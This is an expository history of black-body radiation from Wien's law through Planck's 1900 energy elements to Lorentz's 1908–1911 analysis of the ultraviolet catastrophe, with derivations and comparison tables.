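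For visible light the limit is far out of reach. At 0.5 µm, a body would need a temperature of about 120,000 K to radiate 79 per cent of the maximum. But Heinrich Rubens in Berlin had isolated radiation with a wavelength of about 60 µm, for which Wien's law gives the same percentage at only 1,000 K. Rayleigh pointed out that above this temperature there should be "but little further increase of radiation". Experimenters could test this because they could easily heat a black body to well above 1,000 K.

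Planck had discussed the levelling-off in his March paper, although Nauenberg writes that nobody seemed to notice it before Rayleigh. Planck called it an apparent paradox, since there is in principle no limit to the strength of the electric waves that Hertz had produced. He answered that Hertz's waves are ordered vibrations and heat radiation is disordered, so the two need not behave alike. Rayleigh took the levelling-off as a reason to doubt the law. He proposed a different formula, based on equipartition among the slow vibrations, in which radiation of long wavelength increases in proportion to the temperature. He left it to the experimenters to decide.

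### Lummer and Pringsheim's drifting constant

The decisive measurements came from the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, Germany's national institute of measurement, in Charlottenburg near Berlin. Its optical laboratory studied black bodies partly because industry needed a reliable standard of light. In 1895 Wien and Lummer described how to make a black body from an evenly heated hollow container with a small opening. Lummer and Ferdinand Kurlbaum later built an electrically heated version that reached about 1,600 °C.

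Before 1895 experimenters had to infer black-body radiation from the glow of ordinary materials such as platinum and soot. In *Kritisches zur schwarzen Strahlung*, Lummer and Pringsheim give an example of how wrong the results could be. Paschen had found by two methods that the radiation of soot grows as the 4.53rd power of its temperature, and he thought their agreement could hardly be chance. Yet a thick enough layer of soot follows Stefan's fourth-power law almost exactly. Lummer and Pringsheim suspected that both methods shared an error in the temperature.

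With the new cavities, Lummer and Pringsheim measured how the intensity at a single wavelength changed with temperature. If Wien's law is correct, the logarithm of the intensity plotted against 1/T is a straight line, and its slope gives c₂, which should be the same at every wavelength. The lines were nearly straight, but c₂ rose with wavelength, from 13,900 at 1.2 µm to 15,000 at 3 µm and 16,400 at 5 µm.

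Lummer and Pringsheim later admitted that they might have dismissed these deviations as experimental error if they had not noticed a systematic pattern. Absorption in the air or imperfect mirrors could easily distort the measured intensity at a given wavelength, but by the same percentage at every temperature, so the slope would not change. In 1899 they still left open whether Wien's law was wrong. They then repeated the measurements under better conditions and used a prism of sylvine (potassium chloride) to reach wavelengths of 12 to 18 µm, where the intensity differed from Wien's law by 50 per cent or more. Even at a single wavelength, 17.9 µm, fitting the law required values of c₂ that rose with temperature from 17,200 to 27,600.

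Paschen had continued to find perfect agreement with Wien's law, even where Lummer and Pringsheim's results implied errors of 20 per cent or more. He too had seen deviations at first, but he attributed them to faults in his apparatus and reported that each improvement reduced them. Lummer and Pringsheim were arguing with him about priority, but they quote his own papers on this point. They concluded that his source was not really black.

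Paschen's graphs also made the deviations look unimportant. He plotted intensity against 1/T or 1/λT. Wien's law is accurate to about 1 per cent as long as λT is below about 3,000 µm·K. On a 1/λT scale, all values of λT from 3,000 to infinity lie in a short strip next to zero, and the region where the law works takes up the rest of the graph. Lummer and Pringsheim remarked that plotting against a high enough power of 1/λT could make the region of failure disappear from the graph altogether.

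By October 1900 Paschen had found the deviations from Wien's law himself and written to Planck about them. The next year he admitted that he had been inclined to believe the law must hold for large values of λT because it held exactly for small ones, and he called this a mistake in reasoning.

### Residual rays at 51 micrometres

Prisms could not take the test much further, because they absorb long waves. Rubens and the American physicist Ernest Nichols had found another method in the 1890s. Some crystals reflect infrared radiation almost as well as a metal within a narrow band of wavelengths and poorly outside it. If a crystal reflects 80 per cent of the radiation inside its band and 4 per cent outside, four reflections leave 41 per cent of the radiation inside the band and less than three millionths of the rest. Rubens called the remaining radiation residual rays. Fluorspar (calcium fluoride)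 gives residual rays with wavelengths of 24.0 and 31.6 µm, and rock salt gives 51.2 µm.

Hermann Beckmann, a student of Rubens, had tried this with fluorspar in 1898. To fit Wien's law to his results, he needed a c₂ of 26,000, almost twice the usual value. According to González de Arrieta, Rubens thought at the time that instrumental error could explain the difference. Beckmann's measurements ran only from about −80 to 600 °C. *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies* (Rubens and Kurlbaum, 1901) explains that this range was so narrow that a curve of Wien's form still fitted, though with the wrong constant.

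In 1900 Rubens and Kurlbaum repeated the experiment over the widest range of temperatures they could reach. They used several black bodies, which they cooled with liquid air or solid carbon dioxide, or heated with steam or electricity. In a fuller German account, *Anwendung der Methode der Reststrahlen zur Prüfung des Strahlungsgesetzes* (1901), they describe a furnace they built for the weak rays from rock salt. It was a ceramic cylinder 10 centimetres long, wound with platinum band, with a hole 3 centimetres wide at one end. The radiation passed through water-cooled openings to the crystals, and a mirror focused it on a thermopile, which turns heat into a small electric current. They measured the current with a galvanometer that Rubens had helped to develop, which had a magnetic shield against disturbances from the Berlin traffic.

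The main difficulty at high temperatures was stray radiation of shorter wavelengths. It grows roughly as T⁴, whereas the residual rays grow only about as T, so its share increases roughly as T³. With five rock-salt surfaces, the stray part was already 10 per cent at 600 °C. Rubens and Kurlbaum added a sixth surface, which reduced it to about 8 per cent at their highest temperature, 1,474 °C. To measure and subtract the remainder, they put a rock-salt plate in the beam. The plate absorbed all the residual rays and let through 90 per cent of the stray radiation.

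The table gives Rubens and Kurlbaum's results for rock salt alongside the predictions of three formulas. Each figure is the galvanometer deflection in millimetres, which measures how much more radiation arrives from the black body than from a screen at 20 °C, so it is negative for colder bodies. They measured only relative intensities, so they scaled every formula to agree with experiment at 1,000 °C.

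| Temperature (°C) | Observed | Wien | Rayleigh | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 | −20.6 | −107.5 | −19 | −21.9 |
| −80 | −11.8 | −48.0 | −11.5 | −12.0 |
| 250 | 31.0 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 96 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| 750 | 98.1 | 118 | 97 | 97.2 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1,250 | 164.5 | 141 | 167 | 166 |
| 1,500 | 196.8 | 147.5 | 202 | 200 |

From about 0 °C upwards, the observed deflection rises almost in a straight line, as Rayleigh had expected at long wavelengths, while Wien's curve flattens. Wien's value is twice the observed one at 250 °C and 25 per cent below it at 1,500 °C. On this scale, Wien's law gives a deflection of 194 millimetres for an infinitely hot body, but Rubens and Kurlbaum had already measured 194 at 1,474 °C. Their choice of scale also favoured Wien's law, since, as they noted, the disagreement would have been much greater if they had made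 the curves meet at 1,500 °C.

The experiment ruled out Wien's law more clearly than it confirmed any replacement. Rayleigh's formula came close but deviated systematically, and Lummer and Pringsheim had shown that it failed at short wavelengths. Planck's formula and an empirical one by Lummer and Eugen Jahnke both fitted the measurements, and Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler. In July 1901 Lummer and Pringsheim still saw small systematic differences between Planck's formula and both groups' measurements, and they could not tell whether experimental error caused them. Rubens and Gerhard Michel finally settled the matter in 1921 by confirming Planck's formula to better than 1 per cent.

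### The size of the error

Planck's formula of October 1900 differs from Wien's by a single term. If x stands for c₂/λT, the two formulas are

Wien: E = C λ⁻⁵ ÷ e^x

Planck: E = C λ⁻⁵ ÷ (e^x − 1).

Dividing Wien's law by Planck's law gives 1 − e^(−x), so Wien's law is too low by the fraction e^(−x). With c₂ = 14,388 µm·K, the errors are as follows.

| Wavelength (µm) | Temperature (K) | λT (µm·K) | Wien's law is too low by |
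|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 800 | 0.0000015% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 17% |
| 18 | 1,600 | 28,800 | 61% |
| 51.2 | 1,000 | 51,200 | 76% |
| 51.2 | 1,500 | 76,800 | 83% |

For green light from a furnace at 1,600 K, the error in Wien's law is less than 2 parts in 100 million. An experimenter would need a black body at about 6,200 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to find an error of even 1 per cent at that wavelength. At 51.2 µm and 1,000 K, Wien's law gives only about a quarter of the true intensity. It also underestimates how much the intensity at this wavelength rises between 1,000 and 1,500 K, predicting 10 per cent where Planck's formula gives 57 per cent.

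The formula also explains the drift in Lummer and Pringsheim's constant. Fitting Wien's law to radiation that follows Planck's gives an apparent c₂ of 14,388 ÷ (1 − e^(−x)). At 5 µm this is about 15,200 at 1,000 K and 17,200 at 1,600 K, on either side of the 16,400 they found.

The error in Wien's law depends on λT, not on the wavelength alone. At 51.2 µm and the temperature of liquid air, about 85 K (−188 °C), λT is only 4,400 µm·K, and the law is again correct to within 4 per cent. The large disagreement at that temperature in Rubens and Kurlbaum's table comes mostly from the warm screen. They measured the difference in radiation between the cold body and the screen, and Wien's law, scaled to fit at 1,000 °C, gave far too much radiation for the screen at 20 °C.

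## Planck's formula and the energy elements, October to December 1900

On Sunday 7 October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and his wife visited Max Planck in Berlin. Rubens told him that at the longest wavelengths he and Kurlbaum could measure, the radiation from a black body grew in proportion to its temperature. Planck had a new formula by that evening, and on 19 October he presented it to the German Physical Society as a comment on Kurlbaum's talk. It fitted the measurements, but he had no physical explanation for it. He offered one on 14 December, based on counting the ways oscillators can share equal portions of energy.

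### The October formula

As in his earlier work, Planck started from the entropy S of a single oscillator as a function of its average energy U. The second derivative d²S/dU² had governed how fast entropy grows in that theory, and he now worked with its reciprocal,

R = −1 ÷ (d²S/dU²).

The intensity of the radiation at a given frequency is proportional to U, so every radiation law implies a formula for R. Wien's law gives U = A e^(−B/T), where A and B depend only on the frequency. Planck already knew that this makes d²S/dU² equal to −1/(BU), so R = BU.

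The new measurements led to a different result. If U is proportional to temperature, then U = kT, where k is for now just a constant. Since dS/dU equals 1/T, it is k/U. The second derivative is then −k/U², and R = U²/k.

R was therefore proportional to U when the energy was small and to U² when it was large. Planck added the two terms. With β written for kB, the sum is

R = U(β + U)/k.

When U is much smaller than β, the first term dominates and Wien's law returns. When U is much larger, the second term dominates. To find the radiation law in between, one turns R back into a second derivative and splits the fraction in two:

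d²S/dU² = −k ÷ [U(β + U)] = −(k/β) × [1/U − 1/(β + U)].

Integrating once gives

dS/dU = (k/β) ln(1 + β/U).

The constant of integration is zero, because 1/T must approach zero as the energy becomes infinite. Setting dS/dU equal to 1/T and solving for U gives

U = β ÷ (e^(β/kT) − 1).

Wien's displacement law requires the entropy to depend only on U divided by the frequency, so β must be proportional to the frequency. Converting the oscillator energy to radiation intensity then gives Planck's law, E = C λ⁻⁵ ÷ (e^(c₂/λT) − 1).

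Planck openly told the Society that he had found his formula by constructing "completely arbitrary expressions for the entropy" and picking one of the simplest. The expression he picked also made the entropy S a logarithmic function of the energy U, a form he thought probability theory suggested. Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, attributes the choice to simplicity and correct behaviour at both ends of the spectrum. Klein thinks Planck probably knew of Rayleigh's June paper but gave it no special weight, so the usual story that a failure of equipartition drove him to his formula is wrong.

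Nauenberg calls it purely accidental that the formula turned out to be exact, since Planck had no argument against adding, for example, a term in U³. Other formulas were possible even with the behaviour at both ends fixed. If R is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two terms, instead of their sum, the result is U = 2β ÷ (e^(β/kT) − e^(−β/kT)). This formula has the same two limits for R, but gives 46 per cent more energy than Planck's where β equals kT. It would have predicted a deflection of about −30 millimetres for Rubens and Kurlbaum's body cooled with liquid air, whereas they observed −20.6.

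Planck's formula was a guess, but a safer one than Wien's, which had been confirmed only where λT was small. By October 1900 experimenters had measured the spectrum at both small and large λT, and much of the region between, so Planck had to interpolate between known results. According to his autobiography, Rubens compared the formula with his measurements on the night after the meeting and came the next morning to say that they agreed at every point.

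### Counting energy elements

Integrating the October formula a second time gives the entropy itself:

S = k × [(1 + U/β) ln(1 + U/β) − (U/β) ln(U/β)].

On 26 October Planck wrote to Otto Lummer that this form very much recalled expressions from the calculation of probabilities. He thought any theoretical derivation would have to come from there. This was a change of direction for him. Boltzmann had explained the growth of entropy as the overwhelmingly probable result of molecular motions, but Planck believed that the second law held without exception. Physics World's *Max Planck* quotes his 1882 prediction that physicists would finally have to give up atoms in favour of continuous matter. He had become less hostile to atoms during the 1890s but still made no use of Boltzmann's statistical theory.

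In Boltzmann's theory the entropy of a system is proportional to the logarithm of W, the number of microscopic arrangements that give the same overall state. Planck wrote this as S = k ln W. In 1877 Boltzmann had made the arrangements countable by imagining a gas in which each molecule's energy was a whole multiple of a small amount ε. He treated this as a mathematical device and let ε shrink to zero at the end of the calculation.

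Planck applied the same device to N oscillators of one frequency. He divided their total energy into P equal "energy elements" of size ε and asked in how many ways the oscillators could share them. Two oscillators can share three elements in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. For larger numbers one can draw the elements as a row of P dots and place N − 1 bars among them to separate one oscillator's share from the next. The number of ways to arrange the dots and bars is

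W = (N + P − 1)! ÷ [(N − 1)! P!],

where P! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to P. Planck's own example had ten oscillators and a hundred elements, with shares of 7, 38, 11, 0, 9, 2, 20, 4, 4 and 5. It is one of about 4.3 million million possible arrangements.

When N and P are very large, W is close to (N + P)^(N+P) ÷ (N^N P^P). The average energy U of an oscillator is Pε/N, so P/N can be replaced by U/ε. Taking the logarithm and dividing by N then gives the entropy of one oscillator:

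S = k × [(1 + U/ε) ln(1 + U/ε) − (U/ε) ln(U/ε)].

This is the October entropy with ε in place of β. The displacement law had already made β proportional to the frequency ν, so the energy element must be proportional to it too. Planck called the constant of proportionality h:

ε = hν, and therefore U = hν ÷ (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

Nauenberg finds it plausible that Planck worked backwards, using the entropy he had from October to calculate what W had to be and then finding a matching expression in Boltzmann's paper. This would explain why Planck counted all the arrangements together, whereas Boltzmann calculated the entropy from the most probable distribution of energy among the molecules. Klein quotes the physicist Léon Rosenfeld, who called Planck's calculation "pure heresy" from Boltzmann's point of view. Nauenberg shows that the two methods give the same entropy for very large numbers, although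 Planck never proved it. Planck also had to assume that every arrangement is equally probable, and he told the Society that only experiment could ultimately prove this.

Unlike Boltzmann, Planck did not let ε shrink to zero. If he had, e^(ε/kT) − 1 would have approached ε/kT, and the average energy would have become kT for every oscillator, as equipartition requires. He kept ε fixed at hν because his formula required it. In a 1931 letter to the American physicist Robert Williams Wood, he described the whole procedure as "an act of desperation".

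### Why fast oscillators hold almost no energy

Planck's average energy also follows directly from the Boltzmann distribution if an oscillator can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν and so on. Planck did not argue this way in 1900, but the calculation shows where equipartition fails.

The probability of a state with energy nhν is proportional to qⁿ, where q = e^(−hν/kT). The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), so the fraction of oscillators with exactly n energy elements is (1 − q)qⁿ. The average number of elements is then q/(1 − q), or 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). Multiplying this by hν gives Planck's result for the average energy of an oscillator.

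When hν is much smaller than kT, the steps are so fine that the average energy is very nearly kT. An oscillator is unlikely to receive enough energy from its surroundings to reach even the first step if hν is much larger than kT. The table shows how the average energy changes and gives each row's corresponding wavelength at 1,000 K.

| hν/kT | Wavelength at 1,000 K (µm) | Oscillators with no energy | Average energy as a share of kT |
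|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 14.4 | 63% | 58% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 95% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 99.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 99.995% | 0.045% |
| 20 | 0.72 | 99.9999998% | 0.000004% |

When hν is ten times kT, only about one oscillator in 22,000 has any energy. Those that do have at least 10kT each, but they are so rare that the average energy is less than a two-thousandth of the classical value. Under equipartition, the last column would be 100 per cent in every row.

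### The constants h and k

Planck calculated h and k from two measurements. Kurlbaum had measured how much more a black body radiates at 100 °C than at 0 °C, and in Planck's formula the total radiation depends on k⁴/h³. Lummer and Pringsheim had found that the wavelength of strongest radiation, multiplied by the temperature, is 2,940 µm·K, and in the formula this product depends on h/k.

Because k is the gas constant divided by the number of molecules in a mole, Planck could also calculate that number from the radiation of a hot oven. He divided the known charge carried by a mole of ions by the number of molecules in a mole to get the charge of the electron.

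| Quantity | Planck, December 1900 | Modern value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (joule seconds) | 6.55 × 10⁻³⁴ | 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ | −1.1% |
| k (joules per kelvin) | 1.346 × 10⁻²³ | 1.381 × 10⁻²³ | −2.5% |
| Molecules in a mole | 6.175 × 10²³ | 6.022 × 10²³ | +2.5% |
| Charge of the electron (coulombs) | 1.56 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −2.4% |

J. J. Thomson's recent measurement of the electron's charge was about 35 per cent too high, and an earlier figure by Franz Richarz was only about a quarter of the true value. Planck said that if his theory was correct at all, these relations had to hold exactly. He urged experimenters to test them by more direct methods.

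The constant h predates the energy elements. Nauenberg points out that it already appears in the version of Wien's law Planck published in 1899, where the average energy of an oscillator is hν e^(−hν/kT) in modern notation. Planck's value was 6.885 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, 4 per cent above the modern one. But h was then only one of two constants he had fitted to the data, and nothing in the theory connected it with a smallest portion of energy.

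At long wavelengths, where hν/kT is small, U reduces to kT and h drops out of the formula, so no measurement there could have revealed the constant. But the long-wave measurements led Planck to the −1 in the denominator, which gave an entropy that matched Boltzmann's counting formula. That match led him to treat hν as a portion of energy. A correction made for wavelengths of 51 µm thus led to the idea that physicists later used to explain why the shortest waves in a cavity have less than their classical share of energy. The formula and its constants were reliable outside the range that had prompted the correction, although Planck could not have known this from the fit.

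Planck later wrote, in the chapter *The Law of the Normal Distribution Of Energy* of his textbook on heat radiation, that the formula "was not simply extrapolated from radiation measurements". He said he had found it by looking for the simplest connection between entropy and energy that agreed with the known data. He also noted there that his formula turns into Rayleigh's when h becomes vanishingly small.

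### What Planck meant by the energy elements

Textbooks usually say that Planck discovered in December 1900 that an oscillator can have only certain energies. Historians have disagreed about this since 1978, when Thomas Kuhn argued in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* that Planck had no such idea at the time. In *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*, by Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000), Olivier Darrigol divides them into those who think Planck introduced discrete energies, those who think he still regarded energy as continuous, and those who think he left the matter undecided.

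Klein is the leading defender of the view that Planck's position in 1900 required discrete energy levels. He wrote of a "strict quantization of the oscillator" in 1966, and he maintained his view after Kuhn's book appeared. His best evidence is the December lecture, where Planck says that if energy were continuously divisible, the oscillators could share it in infinitely many ways. Planck therefore takes the energy to consist of a definite number of equal parts, and he calls this "the most essential point of the whole calculation". Klein accepts that Planck did not see how revolutionary the step was.

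Kuhn wrote of Planck that "the concept of restricted resonator energy played no role in his thought" (quoted in the lecture slides *Planck, the Quantum, and the Historians*). In his papers of 1900 and 1901, Planck never stated that the energy of a single oscillator must be a whole multiple of hν. He published nothing on heat radiation between 1901 and 1906, which would be strange for someone who knew that he had broken with classical physics. In his lectures of 1906 he treated an oscillator's energy as continuous and used hν only to set the size of the ranges into which he divided it for counting. According to *Quantization Conditions, 1900-1927* (2020), he had done the same in the derivation of 1900, grouping together all energies between one multiple of hν and the next without forbidding any of them.

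Darrigol, who agrees with Kuhn on this point, relies on a short remark in the December lecture. Planck divides the total energy of a group of oscillators by ε to get P, and adds that if the result is not a whole number, one should take "an integer in the neighbourhood". If every oscillator had a whole number of elements, the total would also be a whole number and would need no rounding. Nauenberg replies that rounding made sense for Boltzmann, who then let ε go to zero, but contradicts Planck's statement that the energy consists of a definite number of equal parts. The remark is weaker evidence than Darrigol suggests, because Planck had begun by assigning arbitrary trial energies to the groups, and he may have rounded P only because the energy he chose was not a whole multiple of ε.

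The rest of Planck's theory fits continuous energies better, because it still relied on Maxwell's equations, in which an oscillator absorbs and emits energy smoothly. Nauenberg regards this as an inconsistency in the derivation, since it is hard to see how an oscillator could be limited to separate energies while exchanging energy continuously. Kuhn's reading avoids the inconsistency because it treats the oscillators' energies as continuous.

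Planck's later recollections do not settle the dispute. In his letter to Wood he wrote that he had assumed energy to be "forced at the outset to remain together in certain quanta", which supports Klein, but he then called this a purely formal assumption to which he had not given much thought. The letter is also an unreliable record of 1900. Planck claimed in it to have known that classical physics could offer no solution, yet he spent about a decade trying to fit h into it. The bombing of Berlin in the Second World War destroyed most of the letters and manuscripts that might have helped.

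Gearhart, in *Planck, the quantum, and the historians* (2002), holds that Planck left the question open. Allan Needell and Peter Galison had taken similar positions in the early 1980s. Needell pointed out that Planck was not trying to describe how an individual oscillator behaves. In 1900 Planck stressed the two constants and the link they made between radiation and the theory of gases. This reading fits the December lecture best, because the calculation requires a fixed size for the energy elements but no account of what a single oscillator does between one multiple of hν and the next. For 1906 the evidence favours Kuhn, since by then Planck had said explicitly that the energy was continuous.

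Planck accepted in 1908, largely because of an analysis by Hendrik Lorentz, that an oscillator's energy can take only separate values. He soon retreated from this and proposed that oscillators absorb energy continuously but emit it only in whole multiples of hν. In the spring of 1915 he wrote to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest that he hated "discontinuity of energy even more than discontinuity of emission".

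## The ultraviolet catastrophe, 1900 to 1911

In 1908, Lorentz analyzed the classical prediction for the radiation in a cavity, the Rayleigh-Jeans law, which follows from giving every mode of the radiation the energy kT. The law is accurate at long wavelengths, but it predicts far too much radiation at short ones and an infinite total energy. Rayleigh published the core of the argument for the law in June 1900. Physicists began to debate the infinite energy only in 1905, more than four years after Planck had found a formula that avoids it.

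### Counting the modes

Take an empty cube with perfectly reflecting walls and edges of length l. A whole number of half-wavelengths must fit along each edge, as on a guitar string, so three positive whole numbers p, q and r describe each pattern. Its frequency is

ν = (c/2l) × √(p² + q² + r²),

where c is the speed of light.

To count the patterns, treat p, q and r as the coordinates of a point. The points form a cubic grid with one point per unit of volume, and the square root is a point's distance from the origin. Patterns with frequencies below ν therefore lie within a distance of 2lν/c. Because all three numbers are positive, they fill only one eighth of a sphere of that radius, so there are about

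(1/8) × (4π/3) × (2lν/c)³ = 4πl³ν³/3c³

of them. Each can vibrate in two directions at right angles, the two polarisations of light, which doubles the number. Dividing by the cube's volume l³ gives 8πν³/3c³ modes per unit volume with frequencies below ν. The number per unit volume and per unit of frequency is the derivative of this, 8πν²/c³.

A mode's energy has two quadratic terms, one for its electric field and one for its magnetic field. By equipartition it averages kT, so the energy per unit volume and frequency is

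u = 8πν²kT/c³.

This is the Rayleigh-Jeans law. Expressed by wavelength, it is 8πkT/λ⁴, which has the form that Wien's displacement law requires.

The total energy per unit volume of all modes up to frequency ν is 8πkTν³/3c³, which grows without limit as ν increases. At 300 K, this formula gives about 0.28 joules for waves longer than 0.5 µm in a cubic metre of empty space. The true figure for all wavelengths is about 6 millionths of a joule. Including waves as short as an atom is wide, about 0.0001 µm, raises the prediction to 35 billion joules, roughly the energy released by burning three quarters of a tonne of petrol. Equipartition gives a solid of N atoms a finite energy because the solid has only 3N modes, but Maxwell's equations set no limit on the number of modes in empty space.

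Dividing the Rayleigh-Jeans law by Planck's law gives (e^x − 1)/x, where x is hν/kT, or c₂/λT. At 300 K and a wavelength of 1 centimetre, x is 0.0048. For small x the ratio is nearly 1 + x/2, so the classical law is 0.24 per cent too high. At 0.3 µm, in the ultraviolet, x is 160 and the classical law is too high by a factor of about 10⁶⁷.

| Wavelength at 300 K | hν/kT | Rayleigh-Jeans law compared with Planck's law |
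|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.0048 | 0.24% too high |
| 1 mm | 0.048 | 2.4% too high |
| 100 µm | 0.48 | 28% too high |
| 10 µm | 4.8 | 25 times too high |
| 1 µm | 48 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ times too high |
| 0.3 µm | 160 | 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ times too high |

According to Planck's law, a cubical cavity at 300 K would need edges about eight light years long to contain, on average, a single energy element with a wavelength of 0.3 µm or less. The classical law fails in the infrared as well as the ultraviolet. At room temperature it is 25 times too high at 10 µm, close to the wavelength at which a body radiates most strongly.

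### From Rayleigh's note to the infinite energy

In June 1900 Rayleigh reached the dependence on wavelength and temperature, though not the numerical factor, by comparing radiation to the vibrations of a string and of a cube of air. He knew that equipartition failed in general "for some reason not yet explained", and suggested only that it might apply to the "graver modes", the slow ones. To cover the whole spectrum he multiplied the result by an exponential factor like Wien's, giving an intensity proportional to

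Tλ⁻⁴ e^(−c₂/λT).

The exponential factor in Rayleigh's formula makes the total energy finite and proportional to T⁴, as Stefan had found. *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2023) points out that the formula Rayleigh actually proposed therefore has no ultraviolet catastrophe.

Readers at the time paid attention to this complete formula and overlooked the reasoning behind it. Klein notes that Rubens and Kurlbaum compared it with four others as if it were just another attempt to fit the data. They did not mention that their long-wave measurements had confirmed what Rayleigh expected from equipartition. When Rayleigh reprinted the note two years later, he added that he had meant to emphasise the proportionality to temperature.

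James Jeans, a young Cambridge mathematician, had approached the same difficulty from the theory of gases. In 1901 he pointed out that the ether has infinitely many degrees of freedom. If a gas can pass any energy to the ether, the equipartition theorem allows no steady state until the gas has radiated all its energy away. He was not sure that the theorem applied to such a system.

Einstein made the argument about radiation explicit in March 1905. He put the equipartition value kT into Planck's relation between an oscillator's energy and the radiation around it, and obtained the Rayleigh-Jeans law without counting any waves. He observed that the law made the total energy infinite. Bomark and Renstrøm credit him as the first to claim that classical physics cannot explain the black-body spectrum.

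That spring Rayleigh and Jeans discussed the question in *Nature*. Rayleigh now calculated the numerical factor and stated that the total would be infinite if the law held at all wavelengths. His factor was eight times larger than the one Planck's formula gives for long waves. He admitted that he had not been able to follow Planck's reasoning and could not see how two calculations based on Boltzmann's ideas could disagree. Jeans (1905), in *On the partition of energy between matter and Æther*, found the mistake in June. Rayleigh had counted negative as well as positive values of the three whole numbers, and so had used the whole sphere instead of one eighth of it. Once corrected, the classical law agreed exactly with Planck's at long wavelengths.

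### Jeans's defence

Jeans accepted that equipartition leads to an infinite energy, but he did not think anyone could observe it. He held that the theorem describes the final state of matter and ether, and that radiation in a real enclosure is nowhere near that state. Boltzmann had defended his rigid molecules in a similar way.

Jeans's argument depends on his assumption that gas molecules send waves into the ether only when they collide. In air at 15 °C a collision lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A push that rises and falls over that time can excite vibrations with similar or longer periods, but has almost no effect on much faster ones, just as pressing slowly on a bell does not make it ring. To be safe, Jeans let every wave with a period above 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or a wavelength above 3 µm, take its full share of energy quickly. Together these waves had only about five billionths of the energy of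 the gas, however large the enclosure.

He argued that the molecules of a gas left to itself would share their energy among themselves within a small fraction of a second. Over minutes, days or centuries, depending on the size of the system, different parts of the gas would reach the same temperature and the slow waves would take up their small share of the energy. The fast vibrations would need "millions or billions of years" to take up theirs, unless the gas was very hot.

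This proposal was serious because it kept a theorem that had a general proof and explained why matter does not lose all its heat to the ether. Jeans also calculated that a cooling gas should stop giving off visible light at a temperature comparable with 1,000 °C, which is the right order of magnitude for the temperature at which hot bodies glow. But the calculation was for a gas, and he did not claim that his formula described the radiation from a hot solid.

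Rayleigh (1905), in *The Dynamical Theory of Gases and of Radiation*, had already replied to an earlier letter from Jeans. He agreed that slow energy exchange could reconcile equipartition with the measured heat capacities of gases, even if the exchange took minutes instead of millions of years, but he did not think this explanation worked for radiation. The fast and slow motions within a molecule might form two separate groups, whereas light has a continuous range of wavelengths. Some waves should therefore gain energy slowly enough for an experimenter to observe, and the light from a small opening in a cavity would depend on how long the cavity had been closed.

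Rayleigh also doubted that the exchange was slow. Red light falling on the blackened face of a thermopile warms it at once, so matter readily turns fast vibrations into heat. He asked why the thermopile does not then shine in the dark. He concluded that equipartition must fail in these extreme cases, though he could not say why.

### Lorentz's lecture in Rome

Hendrik Lorentz, the leading authority on the electron theory of matter, had derived the same law for long waves in 1903 from the collisions of free electrons in a metal. Kox recounts in *Hendrik Antoon Lorentz's struggle with quantum theory* (2012) that Lorentz hoped to show that equipartition did not apply to the ether. Lorentz presented his conclusions to a congress of mathematicians in Rome in April 1908.

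Lorentz considered the most general system he could think of, a box containing neutral atoms, electrons, and electric and magnetic fields. He wrote the electric field as a sum of standing waves, whose sizes play the same mathematical part as the positions of particles. He showed that the whole system obeys Hamilton's equations, the general form of the laws of motion in classical mechanics, provided that one leaves out waves shorter than some limit, which can be as small as one likes. The statistical mechanics of the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs therefore applies to the fields as well as the particles, and each remaining wave has an average energy of kT, regardless of how the matter produces it. Lorentz had hoped for the opposite result, but he told the congress that Jeans's conclusions were inescapable without a profound change in the basic assumptions.

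Even so, Lorentz did not choose between Jeans and Planck. He suggested that the bodies in the experiments might not be black at short wavelengths. If so, they would radiate too little at those wavelengths to reach equilibrium in any reasonable time. He called for new measurements to settle the question.

Wien was appalled, and wrote to Lorentz that one could easily measure how much light these bodies absorb, and that they differed from ideal black bodies by a few per cent at most. He complained to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that Lorentz had not shown himself to be a leader of science. According to *Early Work on Quantum Hypothesis*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, Lummer and Pringsheim also replied in print that experiments had already settled the question in Planck's favour.

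Lorentz conceded in June 1908 and added his own argument against Jeans's law, which implied that a bar of silver at room temperature would give off enough visible light to be seen in the dark. He wrote to his colleague Pieter Zeeman that he did not understand how he had overlooked such familiar facts. He then published a correction, saying that electron theory could hardly yield the right law without a profound change in its foundations.

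Einstein wrote to Lorentz in April 1909 that he admired the beauty of the derivation and knew of no serious objection to it, although he was sure the resulting law was wrong. A more general proof made it harder to blame the error on a poor model of matter.

Lorentz set out the whole case again in the autumn of 1911 at the first Solvay Conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels on radiation and quanta. In his report, *Sur l'application au rayonnement du théorème de l'équipartition de l'énergie* (1912), he worked out the silver example. A black body at 1,200 °C shines brightly. At 15 °C its absolute temperature is about a fifth as high, so under the Rayleigh-Jeans law it should be a fifth as bright at every wavelength. Polished silver absorbs about a tenth of the light that falls on it, and by Kirchhoff's law it emits a tenth as much as a black body at the same temperature. A silver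 plate at room temperature should therefore be one fiftieth as bright as a black body at 1,200 °C, but any light it gives off must be thousands of times weaker than that.

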